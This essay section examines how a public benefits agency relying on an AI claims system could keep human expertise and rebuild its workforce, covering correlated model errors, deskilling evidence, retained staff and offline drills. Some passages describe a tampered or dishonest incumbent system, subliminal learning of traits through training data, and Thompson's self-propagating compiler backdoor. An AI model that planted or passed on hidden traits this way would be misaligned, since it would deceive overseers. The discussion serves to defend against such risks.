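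An older frozen copy of the incumbent system helps in fewer cases. If somebody tampered with the system in March, a copy from January should be free of the change, and running both on the same claims might show what the change did. But the copy will repeat any mistakes the system was already making in January, and it won't reflect later changes in the rules. Commercial developers usually keep the parameters and run the model themselves, so the agency may also be unable to get a working copy unless it secured a contractual right to one before anything went wrong.

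An open-weight model on government machines gives the most secure access, because no supplier could retire the copy. StudentBench suggests that a fairly small model, with 31 billion parameters, can teach well. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 62 gigabytes, which fits on a single large data-centre chip, although teaching thousands of recruits at once would take many chips.

The government could still forbid it. *Homeland Security just BANNED this popular AI from the government* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI, and other companies' products that use it from their systems. DeepSeek offers open-weight models, and one of the department's reasons was that the models might contain malware or other security flaws. Public parameters let anyone test a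 model, but nobody can yet confirm that a model is honest by reading them.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A different model may still get the same claims wrong. Mistakes that different models tend to make on the same questions are called correlated errors. Suppose the incumbent system and a second model each approve or refuse the same 10,000 claims, and each gets 600 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 36 claims, and comparing their decisions will expose the incumbent's other 564 mistakes. If the second model repeats half of the incumbent's mistakes, the comparison will expose only 300.

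Shared mistakes are common in practice. When models in the Colombian law test got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model. All the models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. Even if each got a third of the questions wrong, 15 models with unrelated mistakes would all fail together on only about one question in 14 million.

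The test doesn't show that an agency can pick the best model and ignore the others. The researchers knew which model was best because they had the correct answers, which a rebuilding agency might not have. Their questions also offered a limited set of wrong answers, so models could give the same wrong answer more easily than in an open conversation.

Models from companies with no known connection can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two closely related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from Writer, the figure was 99.87%, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones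 that remain.

The pattern was already visible in older models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed 160 of more than 12,000 exam questions. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had been guessing, about 8 of the 37 would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 did. (Some of these may be faults in the answer key, which is another reason to have people look.)

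A second model is still useful for choosing which claims people should review. In the example, if it shares half of the incumbent's mistakes, the two models will disagree on 600 claims. The incumbent will be wrong on 300 of these, or half, compared with about one in 17 claims in a random sample. Reviewers who read only the disagreements would still have to work out which model was wrong each time, and they would miss the 300 mistakes that both models made.

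### What a second model picks up from the first

The second model also has to learn the agency's work. If the agency trains it on the incumbent system's decisions, it will learn the incumbent's mistakes, even if a different company built the second model. People can at least search the records of those decisions for mistakes.

Researchers have also found a stranger route, called subliminal learning, that leaves nothing obvious to search for. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on only those numbers, and it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

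This is probably a minor danger if the government chooses an unrelated model, because Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two models had different origins. The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is even between related models, and attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added parameters. A liking for cats is also very different from a habit of teaching people badly. But the experiment is a reason not to train an older copy of a distrusted system on the newer version's output, even after people have removed everything that looks suspicious.

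An agency can avoid the further training by giving the tutor the relevant records during each lesson. The tutor could still repeat mistakes in them, but a reviewer could see which records it had used.

### The comparison with two compilers

Computer scientists have met a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into code that machines run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden change that made it insert a backdoor into a computer's login program. The compiler added the same change whenever it translated a new version of itself, so the change survived even though nobody could find it in the source code.

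David A. Wheeler later developed a test that uses a second compiler from an independent source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's own file.

The program from the first step may look different from the suspect compiler, because compilers translate code differently, but it should behave identically. The two files in the third step should therefore match exactly, assuming the suspect compiler reproduces its own file when it compiles its own source. If they don't match, a hidden change is one possible reason. The second compiler can have faults, provided it doesn't contain the same hidden change.

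A second AI model doesn't give the same protection, because no source code fully defines what a tutor should teach. The regulations come closest, but they leave terms such as "changed significantly" undefined. Two good tutors will also explain a rule in different words, so the agency can't compare their lessons bit by bit. It can compare their decisions, but a disagreement doesn't show which tutor is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence, because two models can easily learn the same misconception from the same public text, whereas two programmers are very unlikely to write the same secret change by chance.

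A second AI model can help a good deal with dishonesty, because a distortion that somebody introduced at one developer is unlikely to exist at another. It helps much less with inaccuracy, because two models that learn from the same faulty records may agree perfectly. Wheeler's test for compilers has a similar limit, since it shows only that the program matches its source code, and a mistake in the source passes.

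### General subjects and the agency's own practice

A second model is therefore a much better substitute in some subjects than in others. None of the four dependences is serious for anatomy and the regulations, because several models can teach them, textbooks can expose many of the models' mistakes, and outside doctors or lawyers can mark the tests.

However, models can make mistakes even on public subjects such as Colombian law, where the best model still got about one question in ten wrong. A model's training data may contain even less about the rules of a small benefit scheme, so an agency should test its tutor on those rules before assuming that another company's model will do.

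The agency's own practices are harder to learn from another source. The incumbent system's records may be the only evidence of which office holds old service files, how long officers wait for an employer to reply, or when they average part of a year separately. A tutor built on another company's model would lack this information until the agency supplied those records, and would then depend on the incumbent for accuracy again.

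The assumed two-year schedule for training raters included 10 months of classroom teaching and practice on old cases, and halving that time saved 5 months. Suppose 7 of the 10 months cover general subjects and 3 cover the agency's own practice. If a second model halves only the general part, each recruit still saves 3.5 months, so the objection removes less than a third of the saving, even if nothing could speed up the rest. The objection matters more for how good the recruits become, because the 3 months on the agency's own practice include much of what they need for unusual claims.

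Some of that practice doesn't have to be recovered. Waiting ten days for an employer is a convention, so officials can choose a new number and write it down. How to treat arrears is a question of law, which an appeals board could decide again. But whether a thin service record usually means a missing file is a question of fact, and recruits will have to learn the answer from somebody who remembers it or work it out again on real claims.

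## Training resources to keep outside the AI systems

An agency has to keep some people who remember how to rate a claim, along with a few other resources, through years when the incumbent system works well and nobody seems to need them. It can't produce such people at short notice. The table lists seven resources and the forms of dependence that each reduces.

| Resource | Dependence it reduces | What keeps it current | Main cost |
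|---|---|---|---|
| Retained core | All four | Daily work and regular unaided tests | Salaries |
| Share of real work reserved for people | Accuracy, judging readiness | New claims every day | Slower decisions |
| Procedures people can follow | Access, and accuracy if people have checked them | Corrections by staff who use them | Staff time |
| Past cases with outcomes people have checked | Accuracy, honesty | New cases each year, and a review when a rule changes | Two investigators' time per case |
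| Exams and answer keys written by people | Judging readiness, honesty | New questions for each class | Staff time and secure storage |
| Simulators and equipment that run without the incumbent system | Access | Regular use | Purchase and repair |
| Frozen open-weight tutor on government machines | Access | The current manual, which it reads during lessons | Chips and technicians |

If an agency could afford only one of these resources, it should keep the core of experienced people. They can write a manual or an exam, and replacing them would be slow even with a manual.

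### How large the core should be

Suppose each experienced person takes *r* trainees and a share *q* of them pass. A round of training then adds *rq* qualified people for every one the agency already had, which multiplies its staff by 1 + *rq*. If it starts with *N* people, after *k* rounds it has

*N* × (1 + *rq*)ᵏ

If each person takes two trainees per two-year round, 70% pass, nobody leaves and everyone who qualifies starts teaching, the workforce grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 each round. If AI tutors took over enough of the teaching for each person to manage four trainees, the factor would be 3.8.

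| Years | Staff with two trainees each | Staff with four trainees each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 240 | 380 |
| 4 | 576 | 1,444 |
| 6 | 1,382 | 5,487 |
| 8 | 3,318 | |

With two trainees each, a core of 100 people can staff an office of 400 in four years and an agency of 2,000 in eight. AI tutors would cut the agency's time to six years. They would help the small office less, because it would have 380 people after two years and still need a second round to train the last 20.

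Doubling the number of trainees is a demanding way to save those two years. The agency of 2,000 would also reach its target in six years if each person still had two trainees but 90% of them passed, or if a round took 18 months instead of 24. A tutor that prevents failures could help as much as one that frees up teachers, and it may be easier to build because someone still has to supervise trainees' real work.

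The formula also gives the number of people to keep. To reach 2,000 people in six years with two trainees per trainer, the agency needs 2,000 / 2.4³, or about 145 people, which is 7% of the eventual workforce. To reach 2,000 in four years, it needs about 350.

These figures are optimistic. If 10% of staff leave each year, the multiplier drops from 2.4 to about 1.94, and a core of 100 takes ten years to reach 2,000. It also takes ten years if nobody leaves but new staff work for one round before they teach. That delay seems wise, because without it only 100 of the 1,382 teachers in the fourth round would have done the job before the rebuild began. The rest would have learned it from colleagues, some of them new to the job themselves, and a misunderstanding in the first class could be passed on until it became standard practice.

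The core can't do the agency's whole job in the meantime either. Even if they do no teaching, 100 people each working 140 hours a month, at an hour per claim, can decide only 14,000 claims, about 5% of the 260,000 in the VA standard. The incumbent system can handle the rest after a change of policy, but nothing can after an outage, so officials would have to choose whose claims to decide first.

With no experienced people, *N* is zero and the formula gives zero however good the tutors are. Training could still begin if recruits could check their own work, as they can when they repair a mail server. They can't do this for disability ratings, so the agency would have to borrow people from appeals boards or veterans' organisations, or persuade former staff to return. Ten retirees with two trainees each would take 14 years to produce a workforce of 2,000, and with four trainees each they would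 take eight. AI tutors would therefore save the most time for agencies that had kept the fewest experienced people.

### Why the core has to keep doing the work

An agency might prefer to give its core of human staff other duties and call on them in an emergency, or have them monitor the incumbent AI system. Either way, they might lose the skill the agency was keeping them for.

The best-known evidence about this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the clinics used it only on some days. In the three months before the clinics introduced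 the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In about three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have found fewer adenomas for other reasons. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier, a possibility Rosenbluth also raises in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* Even with the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower share than before they had it. If the AI helps at all, as randomised trials suggest, then either something else had lowered detection both with and without the AI,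 or the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

The rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Unusually high rates often fall back by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the clinics that started highest. In a published reply to letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), under the same title, they described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

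A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. However, some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the group's final rate was hardly better than its first.

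The two studies could both be right. When the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, but their trial does not rule out a moderate lasting loss, because its interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

Other evidence is mixed and limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls this a reassuring signal, but the doctors may have been improving with experience over those three years, which could have hidden a loss of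 skill. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that 77% of US physicians surveyed worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this doesn't show that they had lost any.

So the case that people lose skill by working beside AI is weaker than the headlines about the Polish study suggested. But a retained core of staff could face a much larger change than these doctors did. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies, and the AI only drew boxes on their screens, whereas a rater whose agency has given all her claims to a system no longer rates any. The aviation authority already assumes that unused skill fades, since it wants experienced applicants to have worked as controllers within the past five years.

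Reviewing the incumbent system's decisions is probably not enough practice. Van de Sande and colleagues point out that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A reviewer of finished decisions practises judging them, but not noticing that a file is missing or deciding whom to phone. The researchers recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it.

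An agency should also measure its staff's skills before it introduces the AI system. The Polish clinics could show a fall only because they had records from the months before. If an agency first tests its core staff five years after handing over the work, it will learn how skilled they are but not how much skill they have lost.

### Reserving a share of real claims

The simplest way to keep the core in practice is to give it a share of the real work. If its 145 members spend a quarter of their time on teaching materials and the rest on claims, and each claim takes an hour, they will decide about 15,200 claims a month, or 6% of the total.

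Ordinary software should choose these claims at random, rather than the incumbent system, which might pass on an unrepresentative set, by accident or otherwise. People who get only the claims the incumbent system can't handle will lose touch with ordinary ones and have no easy cases to give a beginner, while people who get only simple claims won't stay able to do the difficult work.

Claimants in the reserved share could be worse off, because they will probably wait longer and officers may make more mistakes than the system. If officers get 8% of claims wrong and the system gets 6% wrong, reserving 15,200 claims adds about 300 wrong decisions a month. It would be hard to justify those errors to the veterans affected on the grounds that officers need practice. Doctors face the same difficulty, since a hospital that switches off a helpful AI for practice may miss growths the AI would have caught.

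The agency can avoid much of this harm by running the system on each reserved claim after the officer has recorded her decision and her reasons. A senior officer then reviews any disagreement before the letter goes out. The officer still does the whole job unaided, and the claimant benefits from both her judgment and the system's. The disagreements also give the agency a regular check on the system, which it would want even if it never expected to rebuild its human workforce.

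### Manuals, cases, exams and machines

The manual should describe the version of the job that people can do, and some copies should be on paper. It should also include details that writers easily forget because software normally supplies them, such as phone numbers, blank forms, the addresses of offices that hold old service files, and instructions for making a payment outside the incumbent system. If core staff use this manual to decide their reserved claims, they will find its mistakes. Somebody should have the authority to correct those mistakes within days. Otherwise, staff will keep private notes, and the official manual will gradually stop matching how they do the work.

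Past cases take more work to prepare. Suppose the agency keeps 1,200 claims, and two people each spend three hours investigating every claim, working separately and without seeing the system's decision. That takes 7,200 hours, or a little over four people's work for a year. Replacing a quarter of the claims each year takes about one full-time person. The agency should also record experts talking through their decisions on some of these claims, since the Digital Tutor's developers relied on recordings of experts teaching.

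Exam claims have to stay out of every AI system, including the tutor. The agency could keep them on paper or on a computer without a network connection. It needs several versions because recruits talk to one another. It also needs answer keys that list the evidence a recruit should have looked for.

The cheapest equipment for simulating phone calls is a stack of cards. An experienced officer plays the employer and reads the facts from a card. This takes up the officer's time, so a language model should usually play the employer instead, but the agency has to run the model itself. Recruits also need telephones, scanners, filing software and a copy of the claims records that they can search without AI. Otherwise, the agency could easily discover too late that its staff can't find a file without asking the incumbent system.

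The agency doesn't change the open-weight tutor's parameters, so lessons that worked last year should work much the same this year. The tutor reads the current rules from the manual during each lesson. Computing time is cheap, but keeping suitable chips and people who know how to start the model costs more. Like any second AI system, the tutor may share the incumbent system's mistakes, so people have to check its lessons against the stored cases. The agency should replace it only when a newer open-weight model produces recruits who do better on the exam.

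Once a year, technicians should start the tutor on a machine with no outside connection and teach a real class with it. Many programs depend on other services in ways users don't notice, for example to check a password or a licence, and it is better for an agency to discover this before an emergency.

### Fallbacks that other organisations have kept

The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse and then had to bring it back. Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the angles of the sun and stars, measured with a sextant. When GPS made this seem unnecessary, the Naval Academy cut its course in stages. At first, students were still supposed to use the sextant but leave the mathematics to a computer, according to TheBlaze's *There was a stir when the Naval Academy stopped teaching this old-school* (2015). Within years, all instruction had ended, and the 2010 curriculum manual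 did not mention the subject. An agency that plans to keep "a basic understanding" of its work among staff who no longer do it should expect a similar loss.

*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) is the Navy's own account of the return of celestial navigation to the Naval Academy. The Academy dropped the subject in 2006 and resumed it in the summer of 2015, with three hours of teaching and with homework and tests based on a printed textbook. Nearly 600 students also saw it in practice on summer training cruises. In a race to Bermuda, the Academy's sailing team stopped using GPS 50 miles offshore and navigated by the stars from there.

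Three hours was too little for most students to learn celestial navigation. A student quoted in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* said the classes taught the theory very well, but learning to use a sextant in the field could take a year. His teacher, Lieutenant Alex Reardon, had been on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded, and said he had felt uneasy because he wasn't very comfortable with celestial navigation. The Navy had restored lessons for its navigators in 2011 but was still rebuilding a curriculum for some enlisted ranks when the article was written.

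The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation because others had kept the knowledge. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and shared some of its curriculum, TheBlaze reports, though the Coast Guard Academy had also dropped the subject from 2005 to 2008, according to U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation*. The method is also in print and works the same way for every navy. An agency could borrow general knowledge from outside too, such as how to read medical evidence, but no outside school teaches the agency's own unwritten practices.

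The Navy also accepted that its fallback, celestial navigation, would be less accurate than GPS. Reardon said GPS can locate a ship to within yards, while even a skilled celestial navigator may be several miles off, which is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbour. A benefits agency likewise has to decide beforehand which parts of its service can run more slowly or less accurately for a while.

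Airline pilots keep their manual skills through practice and regular tests. They fly some of each trip by hand, and examiners check them in simulators in which the automation fails. Even so, in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers cite evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They had flown plenty of take-offs and landings, but the automation failed during a part of the flight when pilots hardly ever took over. For similar reasons, raters who practise only on complete files would be badly prepared.

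Hospitals expect occasional computer failures, so they commonly keep paper forms for ordering tests and drugs, and a separate read-only copy of recent patient records. Staff can practise using these during planned maintenance, which usually lasts a few hours at night, but a cyberattack can last much longer. In June 2024, criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. The hospitals' own doctors and nurses could still do their jobs, but paper forms didn't help because the laboratory couldn't return results at its normal rate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* that the attack showed "how dependent we are on technology for accessing our health services".

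The same agency has since advised organisations to prepare for working without computers. The Independent reports that the agency dealt with 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, and that its chief executive, Richard Horne, wrote that every organisation should have "a plan for how they would continue to operate without their IT". The agency recommends keeping response plans offline or on paper and including ways for staff to communicate without the internet, according to SC Media UK. *UK* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the advice and an accompanying letter from ministers, adds that organisations should test their plans and require suppliers to test theirs and share the results.

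Spending on prevention doesn't remove the need for such a plan. BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told* describes KNP, a transport company that closed after hackers encrypted its systems in 2023, even though it had been spending £120,000 a year on cyber security. But a paper plan mostly helps people who already know their jobs do them without the usual tools. It would be of little use to recruits who had never done the job, so a rebuilding agency also needs teaching material.

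### Objections about cost and staleness

These resources cost money every year, and the agency may never need them. The Navy dropped celestial navigation for a similar reason. Officers had to learn a complex electronic navigation system, and "we don't have infinite training time available", Rear Admiral Michael White told Michigan Public (2016).

If each member of the core costs $120,000 a year, including overheads, a core of 145 costs $17.4 million a year, compared with $240 million for the full workforce of 2,000. The core's members do real work, but the incumbent system could presumably do the same work for very little, so nearly all of the $17.4 million is an added cost.

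A core of 35 would cost only $4.2 million, but it would take ten years to reach 2,000 people instead of six. The government would therefore pay $13.2 million a year to have its workforce back four years sooner if it ever needed it. If the chance of needing it is 2% in any year, that comes to $660 million for each rebuild shortened by four years. For an office that hands out a few thousand small grants, this would be a poor use of money. For a department that decides over three million disability claims a year, it is probably worth paying. (The chance of a rebuild is a guess, and no one has a good way to estimate it.)

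Some skills aren't worth preserving. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine quoted by Rosenbluth, asks whether the loss of skill in colonoscopy matters, and notes that the stethoscope made older ways of examining patients obsolete without harm. Omer Ahmad, who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies that AI differs because people must supervise it for as long as it runs, since the world changes after its training and its performance can get worse. This need for supervision is a reason to keep some raters even if the government is sure it will never want to rebuild the workforce, but checking the system may take far fewer than 145.

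Agencies can also share the cost. Two states with similar benefit rules could keep one set of cases and one exam, and a national audit office could keep the exams for several departments. Sharing works badly for unwritten practices, and most of the money should go to those.

The stronger objection to storing training material without maintaining it is that it goes out of date. Suppose rule changes alter the correct outcome for 5% of the stored claims each year. After ten years, the answer key would be wrong on about 40% of them, and recruits who knew the current law would fail. Celestial navigation has the same problem, even though the stars hardly change. An old sextant still works, but a navigator also needs a nautical almanac, which publishers have to reissue every year.

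Each stored claim should therefore list the rules its outcome depends on, so that a rule change produces a short list of claims to review. Each manual entry, exam and simulator should also have an expiry date and a named person responsible for renewing it. This upkeep is dull, and an agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to skip it because doing so causes no immediate problems. Staff who use the material every week are a stronger protection, because an out-of-date rule gets in the way of their work.

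### Running an office without AI

An agency can test whether its fallback works by switching off the AI in one office, such as one that handles disability claims, and measuring what the office produces.

1. Officials set the target before the drill begins, including the number of claims, the share that must be correct and how long a claimant should wait.
2. Ordinary software draws a random set of new claims, leaving out any in which a delay would do serious harm.
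3. Technicians disconnect the incumbent system from the office for two weeks, along with AI in the email, telephone and search software. Contractors who carry out medical examinations switch theirs off too.
4. Thirty members of the core decide the claims from the manual and ordinary databases. Whenever they get stuck, they note what was missing.
5. Afterwards, people from another office grade a random sample of 400 decisions without seeing what the incumbent system would have decided. The system then runs on all the claims, and a senior officer resolves the disagreements before any letters go out.
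6. Managers publish the results, correct the manual and repeat the drill within a year.

The count should include claims that staff started and set aside, and give the age of the oldest, so that nobody gains by leaving hard files unfinished.

If the agency expected each claim to take an hour, it would expect thirty people working 70 hours each to decide 2,100 claims. If they decide only 1,300, each claim is taking about an hour and 37 minutes. At that speed, 260,000 claims a month would need about 3,000 people instead of 1,860, and the core required for a six-year rebuild would rise from 145 to about 217. But the agency might be able to recover much of the lost time cheaply. If the notes show that officers spent it hunting for phone numbers, the agency needs a better directory rather than more raters.

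Staff in a two-week drill start with no backlog, and because they know it will end, they may work harder than they could for a year. An occasional drill of two or three months would give a better estimate. At least one should be unannounced, because managers who know the date can quietly prepare.

A drill with experienced staff also can't show whether the agency could train new ones. To test that, the agency should take a small class of recruits every year or two and train them using only the independent resources until they decide real claims alone. This costs little extra if the core needs new members anyway. The classes would also replace the assumed values of *r* and *q* with measured ones, although slowly. If 14 of 20 recruits pass, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. At a 50% pass rate, a core of 100 would take ten years instead of eight to reach 2,000 people,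 so the agency would need results from several classes before it could trust its forecast.
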